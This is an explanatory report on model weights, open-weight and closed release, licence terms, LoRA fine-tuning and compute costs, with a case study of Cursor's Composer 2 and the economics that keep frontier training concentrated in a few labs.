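# Centralised frontier training, open fine-tuning and the release of model weights

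## What are model weights, and what does it mean to release them?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its weights are a very long list of numbers that its developer works out in training and stores in a file. These numbers account for most of the difference between a strong model and a weak one. Anyone who has the file can run the model and change it. Most people who use AI never have such a file and instead type into an app, while a company runs the model on its own machines and sends back the text.

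A few companies train frontier models, the most capable models at any given time, and many other firms adapt models to their own purposes. Some developers keep their models' weights private and sell access, while others publish the weights for anyone to download. The debate over which is better depends on a few technical terms that people often use loosely.

### From a list of numbers to a letter about the rent

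Suppose a model receives the lease sentence "The tenant shall pay the rent on the first day of each month" up to the word "each". The software splits this text into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a row of numbers and passes those numbers through a stack of layers. The basic operation in a layer takes numbers x₁, x₂, x₃ and computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃, where each w is a weight. After the last layer, the model outputs each vocabulary token's probability of coming next. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, according to its model card, *Kimi K3*.

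Before training, the weights are random, so "month" has roughly the same chance as any other token, about 1 in 160,000. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest training stage. The developer feeds in an enormous general body of text and scores each prediction with a loss, L = −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. For "month" the loss starts near 12. The training software then works out, for every weight, which direction of change would lower the loss, and moves the weight a small step η that way:

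w(new) = w(old) − η · ∂L/∂w

After many such steps, p for "month" might be 0.9 and the loss about 0.1. By then the weights also encode a lot about leases, grammar and arithmetic, because this helps with prediction.

A model that has only been pretrained continues text rather than answering questions. Given "When is my rent due?", it may well produce another question, because questions on web pages often come in lists. So the developer trains the same weights further, on sample conversations and on scores for the model's own attempts, until the model answers questions and refuses some requests. Any training after pretraining is called post-training, whoever does it. Fine-tuning is post-training that adapts an existing model to a particular task, style or body of data. The housing association might train the model on a few thousand of its old letters until the drafts cited the right clauses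 and matched the office's style. Some methods adjust only a small share of the weights, which makes fine-tuning even cheaper.

Inference means running the trained model. When a tenant writes in, for example, the model drafts a reply token by token, and its weights do not change.

Engineers also call weights parameters. Strictly, parameters are all the numbers learned in training, and weights are nearly all of those, but most people use the two words interchangeably and give a model's size as its parameter count. Running a model takes more than its weights. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, defines a model as the architecture (the plan of the layers), the parameters and the code for running them.

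Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes, or about 4.5 bits per parameter, because Moonshot stores the weights in a compressed format. Most layers are split into 896 blocks called experts, and only 16 of them process any one token, so about 104 billion parameters are active at a time. This reduces computation but doesn't save much memory, because the next token may need different experts and all the weights have to be kept available.

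Permission to hold a model is worth less to someone who can't afford to run it, and the hardware needed depends on the model. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running it on two linked Apple desktop computers with about a terabyte of memory between them, which a housing association could conceivably buy. Kimi K3 would not fit on those computers, and analysts cited in Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot seeks revenue sharing deals with US tech giants* expect few users to run it on their own infrastructure because of the computing cost.

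### Who holds the file

The association could get its letter-writing model in several ways, and they differ in who ends up with the weights.

With hosted access, the provider keeps the weights. The association sends a tenant's question to the provider's computers, through an app or a programming interface (API), and receives a draft. Claude Opus 5.5, from the American company Anthropic, works this way. In his lecture *Open Language Models*, Nathan Lambert (2026), a researcher who has helped build openly published models, says that customers can reach Claude and OpenAI's GPT only through an API, unlike open models. The provider can also change or withdraw the model.

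In hosted fine-tuning, the association uploads its old letters, the provider trains a copy of the model on them, and the association can use the adapted model but doesn't receive its weights. The developer of a closed model decides whether to offer this. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, describes the original developer as prohibiting, mediating or overseeing any such change. If the model is open-weight, another company can offer the service. The licence for Kimi K3, for example, sets terms for firms that sell inference or fine-tuning on the model.

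An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, such as Muse Spark Open, which Meta released on 15 October 2026. The association could copy the file, train the model on its letters and run it in the basement with no connection to Meta. The release came with support for supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and reinforcement learning (training on scores for the model's own attempts), according to *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) from PyTorch, a software project whose tools many developers use to train models. Developers use the same broad methods in their own post-training. Meta gave the model extra safety training before release because a downloaded copy runs without the guardrails of Meta's own services.

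Companies can also host open-weight models and sell access to them. When Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in July 2026, Willison counted seven providers already selling access to the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, mostly at Moonshot's own price. A customer of one of these providers has much the same daily experience as a customer of Anthropic. But when something goes wrong, the customer can move to another host or download the weights, and no single company can take the model away.

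Open source, in the strict sense, requires more than releasing the weights. Lambert defines it as releasing the weights, training data and code, enough for someone else to replicate the model. The Open Source Initiative's definition requires the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and information about the data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. A companion page, the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, calls for all the training data that the developer can legally share, but allows for some raw data that can't be shared. Users must also be free to run the system for any purpose without asking permission.

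Few models meet this definition. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the required account of the data. Apertus, built by two Swiss universities and the supercomputing centre CSCS, comes close. Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* lists its training data, code, weights and methods as all documented and reproducible, in sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters, and CSCS (2026) gives its licence as Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. However, the download page, Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, also requires users to accept an acceptable use policy and share their contact details, which a strict reader of "any purpose" could object to. Another candidate is Ai2's *Olmo 3*, a family of models from an American non-profit institute, which published the stages of development along with the finished weights and made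 the models' behaviour traceable to their training data.

The housing association would gain little from this extra material, since it does not intend to repeat the training, but researchers gain more. Ai2 points out that people who study language models often have only the final weights, so they cannot see how an ability developed. Its Olmicro release of 30 November 2026 therefore includes copies of the weights saved throughout training, so that a researcher can go back to an earlier point and try a different training recipe from there. The release contains five small models, with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters.

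### What a licence permits

Once a developer publishes a file, anyone can copy it. The licence sets out what they may lawfully do with the copy.

Permissive licences allow almost any use of a model. Under the MIT licence, users may run, modify, sell and pass on the model, provided they keep the copyright notice with it. Apache 2.0 is broadly similar. Lambert lists DeepSeek's models and GLM-5.2 under MIT, and Alibaba's Qwen, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0.

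Custom licences, such as Kimi K3's, add conditions. The text, on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page, begins with a broad grant much like MIT's, then adds two conditions. A company that sells "Model as a Service", meaning access to inference or fine-tuning over which the customer has meaningful control, needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if its total revenue passes 20 million US dollars in any twelve months. The total includes affiliates' revenue, even if it is unrelated to Kimi, so every large cloud company already exceeds the threshold. Thresholds of this kind let a developer claim a share of what hosts earn from its model. The second condition is that a commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3" prominently. Purely internal use is exempt from both conditions. The housing association's letters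 go out to tenants, so its use may not count as internal, but neither condition applies because it rents no models to anyone and its product is far too small for the branding rule.

Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open contains both of these conditions and adds restrictions on use. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) reported that the licence forbids military and critical-infrastructure uses and requires a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label. It also reported that companies need a separate agreement if they sell the model as a hosted service and gross more than 20 million dollars over twelve months. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) gave the threshold as 20 million dollars a month. The annual figure seems more likely, because Lambert's lecture five days later grouped Meta's threshold with Kimi K3's. Lambert also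 noted that the conditions extend to the model's outputs, which leaves it unclear whether a firm can safely train another model on text generated by Muse Spark Open.

Some developers have tightened their licences, while others have loosened them. Kimi K2 was released in July 2025 under an MIT licence with a single added branding clause, and K3's licence added the revenue threshold. GLM-5.2 was released under MIT, but its successor, GLM-5.3, requires a security review of companies above 10 billion dollars. Google placed use restrictions on the first three generations of Gemma, then released the fourth under Apache 2.0 without them.

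It is hard to know how much these clauses bind anyone, because courts have tested few of them. Lambert reports that almost nobody complies with the branding requirements and expects Meta to pursue only egregious violations. A provider of hosted access can close a violator's account, but a developer that has released its weights has to find the violator and sue. A lawsuit is a real threat to a cloud company but not much of one to an anonymous user.

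Writers also misuse the vocabulary most often when licence terms are involved. Lambert thinks Meta's use policy alone disqualifies Muse Spark Open as open source, but press reports describe Meta's plans as "open-source". Moonshot has been more careful, and Willison credits it for consistently calling K3 "open weight".

### Two separate choices

Debates about release often confuse how many organisations train frontier models with who may hold and modify those models. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, did so in an August 2026 essay. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reports that he argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and that Meta promised as part of the same commitment to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Meta released them in October, so many more people can now hold and modify the model. But Meta trained it, and anyone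 who wants a better model must wait for Meta or another well-funded developer to produce one. Conversely, if a dozen new companies each trained a frontier model but sold only hosted access, training would be far less concentrated, but the models would be no more open than before.

| | Developers keep the weights | Developers publish the weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Few organisations train frontier models** | Customers everywhere depend on a few providers, who decide who may use and adapt the models. Claude Opus 5.5 reaches its users on these terms. | Anyone may hold and alter the models, but a few developers still decide what they train next and whether to publish it. Releases such as Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open point this way. |
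| **Many organisations train frontier models** | Customers choose among many rival providers and hold none of the models. | Many independent sources produce models that anyone may hold and alter. Apertus is an example at a much smaller scale. |

The bottom row is hypothetical for frontier models. Apertus, at 70 billion parameters, is a fortieth of the size of Kimi K3. A single company can appear in both cells of the top row because it decides separately for each model whether to release the weights. A few days before Meta published Muse Spark Open, it unveiled a stronger model, Muse Wonder, and kept the weights. A full release means publishing the weights of a developer's most capable model. Kimi K3 was a full release, since Moonshot described it as its most capable model to date, but Muse Spark Open was not.

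What benefits and harms would follow if the few frontier developers let anyone download their most capable models? Do the cost of training and the labs' own statements make such a release unlikely?

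## How does one large training run become thousands of adapted models?

When a housing association's staff use an AI application to write to a tenant, they rely on six kinds of work: supplying chips, pretraining the model, post-training by its developer, hosting, fine-tuning by a downstream firm, and building the application. A downstream firm adapts or builds on a model it did not pretrain. Some companies do only one of these jobs, and a few do nearly all of them.

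### Who pays whom

Developers train models on graphics processing units (GPUs), most of which Nvidia sells. A developer either buys GPUs and builds a data centre, or rents them from a cloud company.

Pretraining brings in no revenue by itself. The developer pays for chips, electricity, staff and data, and ends up with a model that continues text, which few customers want. Post-training adds the cost of more computing and the wages of people who write sample conversations and grade answers. Until the model is on sale, investors or the developer's other businesses have to cover these costs.

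Revenue starts with hosts, which run the model and charge by the token, usually more for output than for input. The developer of a closed model either hosts it or licenses a cloud company to do so, and earns something on every token either way. If a model's weights are released under MIT or Apache 2.0, an independent host can keep everything its customers pay. Licence conditions like Kimi K3's let the developer collect some of that money.

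The downstream firm pays for computing while it fine-tunes, and again, to a host or for its own electricity, whenever someone uses the result. Its customers usually pay a subscription. Cursor, whose editor lets AI models write and revise code, sells subscriptions from 20 dollars a month, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A downstream firm has good reason to want its own model when its suppliers also compete with it and squeeze its margins. For years Cursor has bought access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also sell coding tools, and Futurum Group's *Why SpaceX-Cursor Works for Both* (2026) describes the effect as a margin squeeze.

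### Training a small addition to a large model

For most purposes, a firm can adapt a model without changing most of its weights. The usual method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2021.

A layer of a language model multiplies its input, a row of numbers x, by a table of weights W. If W has d rows and k columns, it holds dk numbers, and full fine-tuning may change all of them. LoRA leaves W frozen and trains two thin tables beside it: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns. The layer then computes

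h = Wx + BAx

The product BA has the same shape as W, so it can shift any part of the layer's output, but B and A together hold only r(d + k) numbers. For a table with d = k = 8192 and r = 16:

- W holds 8192 × 8192 = 67,108,864 numbers, all frozen.
- B and A hold 16 × (8192 + 8192) = 262,144 numbers, all trainable.

The trainable part is 0.39% of the size of the original. B starts as all zeros, so at first BA adds nothing and the model behaves exactly as before.

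Training fewer numbers limits what the adapter can learn. A reduces 8,192 input numbers to 16, and B expands those 16 back out, so whatever the adapter adds to the output is a mixture of 16 fixed patterns. Sixteen patterns are plenty for teaching a model to write in the housing association's style and cite the right clause, but they may be too few for teaching it a large body of new knowledge. In that case, the firm can raise r and train more numbers, or go back to full fine-tuning.

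LoRA mainly saves memory. During training, the software stores several extra numbers for each weight it is changing, such as the latest correction and running averages of earlier ones. In full fine-tuning these can take up more room than the weights themselves, but LoRA needs them only for A and B. The finished adapter is also a small file. A host can keep one copy of the base model in memory and switch adapters between customers, so a thousand adapted models need not cost a thousand times as much to keep available. Alternatively, the firm can add BA to W permanently and run the result like any other model.

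### 150,000 to one

Engineers estimate the arithmetic in a training run as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model trains on. Each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model reads a token. Working backwards to improve the weights takes about four more: two to carry the error back through the layers and two to find each weight's own correction. In a model split into experts, N counts only the active parameters.

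Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 32 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Another firm then fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens, or about 75 million words.

- Pretraining: 6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations
- Fine-tuning: 6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁸ ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁹ operations

N cancels out, so the ratio is 150,000 to 1 for any model size. If one chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the fine-tuning takes about 13 hours of chip time and the pretraining about 230 years. (A model this large would have to be spread over several chips, but the total chip time is the same.) The housing association's archive of three thousand letters, at 500 tokens each, comes to only 1.5 million tokens, so the ratio for a single pass over it is ten million to one.

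LoRA cuts the compute for fine-tuning by only about a third, because the software still has to run every token through the frozen weights and carry the error back through them. It skips only the last two of the six operations.

The estimate leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments. It also assumes that fine-tuning uses a fixed dataset, which is wrong for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data by attempting each problem, often several times, and the firm pays for every token it generates. The firm can keep generating attempts while it has useful problems and money, so nothing in the formula keeps D small.

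### On someone else's computers

Hosted fine-tuning services differ in how much they leave to the customer.

Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, launched a fine-tuning service called Tinker in October 2025. The customer writes the training program on an ordinary computer and decides what data to use, how to score the model's answers and when to stop. The heavy computation runs on the company's machines. Tinker trains LoRA adapters for open-weight models, including Qwen models, and the customer can download the finished adapter and use it with the public weights elsewhere.

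Closed developers give customers less control. OpenAI and Google have sold fine-tuning for some of their GPT and Gemini models. Typically the customer chooses only the examples and a few settings, and can't move the adapted model to another host. When the developer retires the base model, customers lose the adapted version too. The developer can also screen the training data, for example to catch attempts to remove safety training.

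A firm that trains downloaded weights can change them however it likes, but it has to solve its own engineering problems. The housing association would be better off with a hosted service, which gives it the same letters with no machines to look after and probably takes away nothing it would have used. Holding the weights is more useful the more deeply a firm wants to change the model.

### What the counts leave out

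In April 2025 Alibaba said that developers had published more than 100,000 models derived from its Qwen family on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. The number is certainly higher now.

The count does not measure how many useful products exist. Hugging Face lists adapters, full fine-tunes, blends of several models and compressed copies as derivatives of the base model, so one popular release can collect dozens of near-duplicates. Many other derivatives are student exercises or experiments that nobody has used since. The count also excludes adapted models that their owners keep private, including some of the most heavily used, such as Cursor's Composer 2.

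### Composer 2, where fine-tuning stopped being cheap

Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026 as its own coding model, without mentioning that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. Within hours, a developer who goes by Fynn intercepted the editor's traffic and found that the model's internal name began with "kimi-k2p5". VentureBeat reports that Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger then called the omission a mistake. In a statement that Willison reproduced, Moonshot said it was proud to provide the foundation, and that Cursor used K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership.

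Fynn called Composer 2 "just Kimi K2.5 with RL" (reinforcement learning). Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, answered that only about a quarter of the total computing behind the model had gone into Moonshot's Kimi base, and that the rest, about three times as much, was Cursor's own training. In the textbook case above, the downstream firm's share of the computing would be less than a thousandth of one per cent. Robinson had an obvious interest in making Cursor's share sound large, and it is unclear exactly what he counted. But even if he was out by a factor of ten, Cursor was doing a different kind of work from fitting an adapter to some letters.

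*Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) says the team first compared possible base models on how well they predicted Cursor's internal code, their knowledge of programming, their ability to keep track of a changing state, and their efficiency. The team chose Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. There weren't many large alternatives from Western developers at the time. VentureBeat points out that Google's Gemma 3 went no higher than 27 billion parameters and that the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models activates only 5.1 billion per token.

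Cursor then continued pretraining the model on a very large dataset, mostly code, using the same next-token objective as Moonshot had. To check that this was worth the money, the team gave three copies of a smaller Qwen model different amounts of the extra pretraining, then put them all through the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Copies that predicted code better after the extra pretraining earned higher rewards during reinforcement learning. This suggests that a firm can't always make up for gaps in the base model with clever post-training, though three copies of one small model are weak evidence for a general law.

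The last stage was reinforcement learning, which updated all the weights instead of using LoRA. The model attempted each programming task several times inside a sandbox (an isolated computer with its own copy of the code), and the training adjusted its weights to favour what had worked. The sandboxes imitated real Cursor sessions, including the available tools, and Cursor's platform could manage hundreds of thousands of them in a single cluster. The team also trained the model to summarise its progress when it ran short of space, and rewarded summaries that led to a finished task.

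This took skills that most downstream firms don't have. Cursor wrote its own low-level code for the chips and found that a faster, slightly less exact way of rounding numbers in one format made training fail after about a hundred steps. Fireworks ran the model to produce attempts while Cursor's machines updated the weights. Tiny numerical differences between the two systems could send the same token to different experts, so the team recorded the experts chosen during each attempt and reused most of those choices in training. After every step, Cursor sent Fireworks only the changes to the weights, which compressed to a few gigabytes for a trillion-parameter model. The arrangement falls somewhere between hosted fine-tuning and training downloaded weights, and a standard hosted service would probably not have allowed it.

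Two months later, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* named the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint as the starting point for its new model. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports Cursor's claim that its own training made up 85% of the total computing. If both percentages are right and count the same things, Cursor's training went from using three times as much computing as the base model's training to nearly six times as much.

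### Did the adapted model win?

Cursor tested Composer 2 on three benchmarks. Cursor built the first, CursorBench, from its own engineers' coding sessions, where requests are short and vague and the typical solution changes 181 lines. SWE-bench Multilingual tests whether a model can fix reported problems in public software projects, usually by changing around ten lines. Terminal-Bench tests how well a model completes tasks on the command line.

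| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (the base) | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 (77.8) | 58.0 (65.4) |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |

*Scores in per cent, from the Cursor Research Team. Figures in brackets are the ones the models' developers reported.*

Composer 2 scores 25 points higher than its base model, K2.5, on CursorBench, but its gains on the other benchmarks are much smaller. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the gain nearly disappears if K2.5 is given the 73.0 that Moonshot reported rather than the 65.1 it scored in Cursor's software. This is roughly what one would expect from training a model in simulated Cursor sessions. Compared with closed models, Composer 2 beat Opus 4.6 on CursorBench and lost to GPT-5.4 on all three benchmarks.

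A company's results on its own benchmark deserve some suspicion. The Composer 2 team presented CursorBench as free of contamination, meaning that no model had seen the answers in training. In July 2026, Cursor disclosed in a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5* that an old copy of its code had accidentally got into that later model's training data, giving it an advantage of unknown size on the benchmark.

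*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, ranked Composer 2.5 third on its index of coding agents and second for both time and cost per task. The adapted model stands out most on cost. Cursor charges $0.50 per million tokens read and $2.50 per million written. By Cursor's own figures, which The Decoder cites, a CursorBench task costs less than $1 with Composer 2.5 and up to $11 with its rivals. A firm that needs one kind of work done millions of times may care more about the lower cost than about a few points of accuracy.

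Older studies of smaller models are consistent with this. In 2024 the company Predibase used LoRA to fine-tune 310 models, from base models of at most 8 billion parameters, on 31 tasks. On average the tuned models beat GPT-4, then among the strongest general models, by 10 points. The tasks were mostly narrow, with a fixed form of answer, and GPT-4 still did better on broader ones such as writing Python code. A year earlier, Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft had found that a general model could beat a specialised one in medicine. Med-PaLM 2, which Google had tuned for medical questions, scored 86.5% on a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4, with no medical training beyond its general pretraining, scored 90.2% once the researchers had found a good way to prompt it.

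The two cases seem to differ in how much general reasoning the task needs. To sort complaints into categories or fill in a form consistently, a model mostly has to learn what the customer wants, and a small one can do that from examples. An exam question about an unusual patient draws on much broader knowledge, so a larger base model helps more than extra training. Coding in Cursor needs both, which may be why Cursor had to start from a trillion-parameter base and then train it so heavily.

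General-purpose models also differ considerably on narrow work, so a firm that tries several first may not need to fine-tune one. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* reports the scores of three such models on a benchmark of legal tasks: 19.6% for Grok 4.7, 6.7% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and 2.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

### From customer to subsidiary

In April 2026, a month after Composer 2, Cursor wrote that it had been "bottlenecked by compute" and would train on the data centres of xAI, the AI developer that SpaceX had absorbed. The agreement let SpaceX either pay Cursor 10 billion dollars for the collaboration or buy the company for 60 billion. SpaceX chose to buy, and the two companies signed a binding all-stock deal in June (Dina, 2026, *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*). They closed it on 14 August. In its announcement, Cursor (2026) said it stood to gain access to "the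 largest fleet of GPUs in the world".

By then Cursor was also moving away from borrowed bases. When it released Composer 2.5, it said it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX's AI division, using ten times as much computing. The size of that run helps explain the move. The Kimi base accounted for 15% of the computing behind Composer 2.5 but would account for only 1.5% of a run ten times the size, so reusing it would save little computing and tie the firm to a size and design that someone else chose. The first joint model, Grok 4.5, came out in July, after training that included trillions of tokens of Cursor's data on how programmers work with code and with AI agents. Its successor, Grok 4.7, has an even larger base. It scored 46.3% on CursorBench 4.0, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 41.7% and behind Fable 5.1 at 51.8%, so even with its own chips, base model and benchmark, Cursor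 did not have the best model for its own kind of work.

Two weeks after SpaceX's purchase of Cursor closed, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced that OpenAI would stop providing its models to Cursor, proposed 12 November as the last day, and ruled out supplying future models in the meantime. OpenAI said it could not trust SpaceX to keep to its terms, and cited earlier breaches by Elon Musk's companies. Cursor's editor, which SpaceX renamed Grok Build at the end of November, still had OpenAI's existing models in early December, and AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) reports that the deadline had moved, with no new date. Moonshot cannot cut off Composer 2.5 in this way, because the weights of Kimi K2.5 are already public under a licence that allows commercial use. Cursor said in July that it would keep offering Composer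 2.5 and releasing new models of that size.

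## Why is frontier training concentrated in a few labs?

Cursor built a good coding model on Moonshot's base model, but to train a much larger base model of its own, it joined a company that already owned the chips. Few companies own enough chips for such a training run, and not many more can pay for the research that comes before it.

### What a frontier model costs

The research nonprofit Epoch AI uses developers' disclosures to estimate how much computing went into AI models. Its highest estimate, as reported by Our World in Data, is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. That is more than three hundred times the computing used for the pretraining run in the earlier example. Many of the newest leading models have no estimate, so another model may have used more.

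Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, turn operations into dollars with a simple formula:

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed of a chip × utilisation × 3,600) × rent per chip-hour

The pretraining estimate assumes a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, utilisation (the share of peak speed a chip achieves) of 15% to 35%, and a rent of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, GPT-6 Astra would have needed about a billion chip-hours, or roughly $2.1 billion. The true cost could be well below this, because newer chips do more work per dollar, or above it if much of the run was reinforcement learning, which keeps chips less busy. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's cost estimates up to July 2026, before Astra came out, and puts the most expensive run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about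 ten times the cost of GPT-4. A final run at the frontier therefore probably costs between several hundred million dollars and a couple of billion. Good models can cost much less. According to Epoch AI, comments from Anthropic suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, cost "a few tens of millions of dollars".

The final training run usually costs less than the work before it, which includes testing ideas at various scales, generating training data and training models that are never released. Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on computing for research and development (R&D) with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models.

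| Developer | Period | R&D computing | Share for final runs | Final runs in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |
| MiniMax | late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |

*The last column multiplies the two before it. All the shares are estimates with wide margins.*

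Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a lab wants to be sure its methods are right before it bets heavily on one run. The article gives Grok 4 as a possible example of what happens when a lab bets too early. xAI pretrained the model on more data than anyone had used before, but assessors did not find it much better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some people suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' improved methods.

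Anthropic's prospectus for its planned share sale, published in October 2026, gives unusually full accounts for a leading lab. Compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*). Most of the 2026 sum went to R&D, and less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). In the third quarter alone, compute cost $9.9 billion and staff cost $1.7 billion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). In all of 2023, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*).

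According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

Data is the hardest item to price, because developers rarely say what they pay for it. One disclosed figure comes from 2025, when Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

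### Twelve firms, then two

A developer pays for training once, however many customers it ends up with. Suppose that all the customers in a market together yield a gross profit of P over a model's life, meaning revenue minus the cost of running the model for them. Suppose also that each developer has to spend F to have a competitive model. If n firms share the profit equally, each of them earns P/n and breaks even only if

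P/n ≥ F, which means n ≤ P/F

Suppose the firms that train frontier models split $12 billion in gross profit equally. If a model costs each firm $1 billion, twelve firms can break even. If it costs $5 billion, only two can, because a third would cut each firm's gross profit to $4 billion and leave each with a $1 billion loss.

In real markets, firms don't earn equal shares. A leader that took three quarters of the $12 billion would leave $3 billion, too little for even one rival to recover $5 billion in costs. Competition also pushes prices down, so twelve firms would probably earn less in total than two. Some developers, however, don't have to break even on their models, at least for a while. Google and Meta can fund them from advertising, and a government could fund them from taxes. OpenAI had costs of $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors'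 *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, and used investors' money to keep operating.

The example also holds P constant, but in reality P is growing very fast. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). If F were fixed, that growth would have made room for several more labs, but developers choose F. If buyers prefer the best model, a lab that earns more can spend more on the next one, and its rivals have to follow or fall behind. The economist John Sutton described this pattern in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), which argues that where firms compete by spending on quality, a bigger market can lead to bigger budgets instead of more firms. In the example, if P triples to $36 billion and F triples to $15 billion, there is still room for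 only two labs.

Anthropic's figures give an idea of F. Based on the shares above, the company spent at least $4.5 billion on R&D computing in six months. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. They cannot match that spending from their revenue, so they have a strong reason to look for cheaper ways to keep up.

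### Chips, power and people

A newcomer with $5 billion would still have to find the chips. Anthropic describes the market for compute as "intensely competitive" in its prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Its main cloud suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell AI products and could put their own needs first. Anthropic has committed at least $542 billion to future compute and infrastructure. About half of what it bought in the third quarter was on short-term contracts, which cost it significantly more than its multi-year ones. A newcomer would presumably pay the higher price for everything.

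Large labs can also borrow on better terms. Broadcom has agreed to absorb losses on a $63 billion chip lease if Anthropic defaults. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier labs, but few start-ups have a chipmaker that will cover losses if they default.

However, Epoch AI estimates that the leading labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and those inside Google and Meta) together had less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Much of the rest ranks posts and advertisements, serves other cloud customers or runs smaller developers' models. The labs' share may rise above half. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with a fifth of the world's total and their share grew by a third each year, they would hold about 80% within five years.

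The chips need buildings and electricity too. Epoch estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front. OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025.

Experienced researchers are scarce, and labs compete hard to hire them. Mark Zuckerberg hand-delivered soup to some of those he wanted for Meta. Anthropic's quarterly staff costs rose from $489 million to $1.7 billion in a year, partly because it employed more people. The need for talent is a weaker barrier to new labs than the need for data centres, because researchers can leave and take what they know with them, as Mira Murati did when she left OpenAI and founded Thinking Machines Lab.

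A popular product also supplies training data. Cursor, for example, contributed data to Grok 4.5 that a company without a widely used editor could not have collected.

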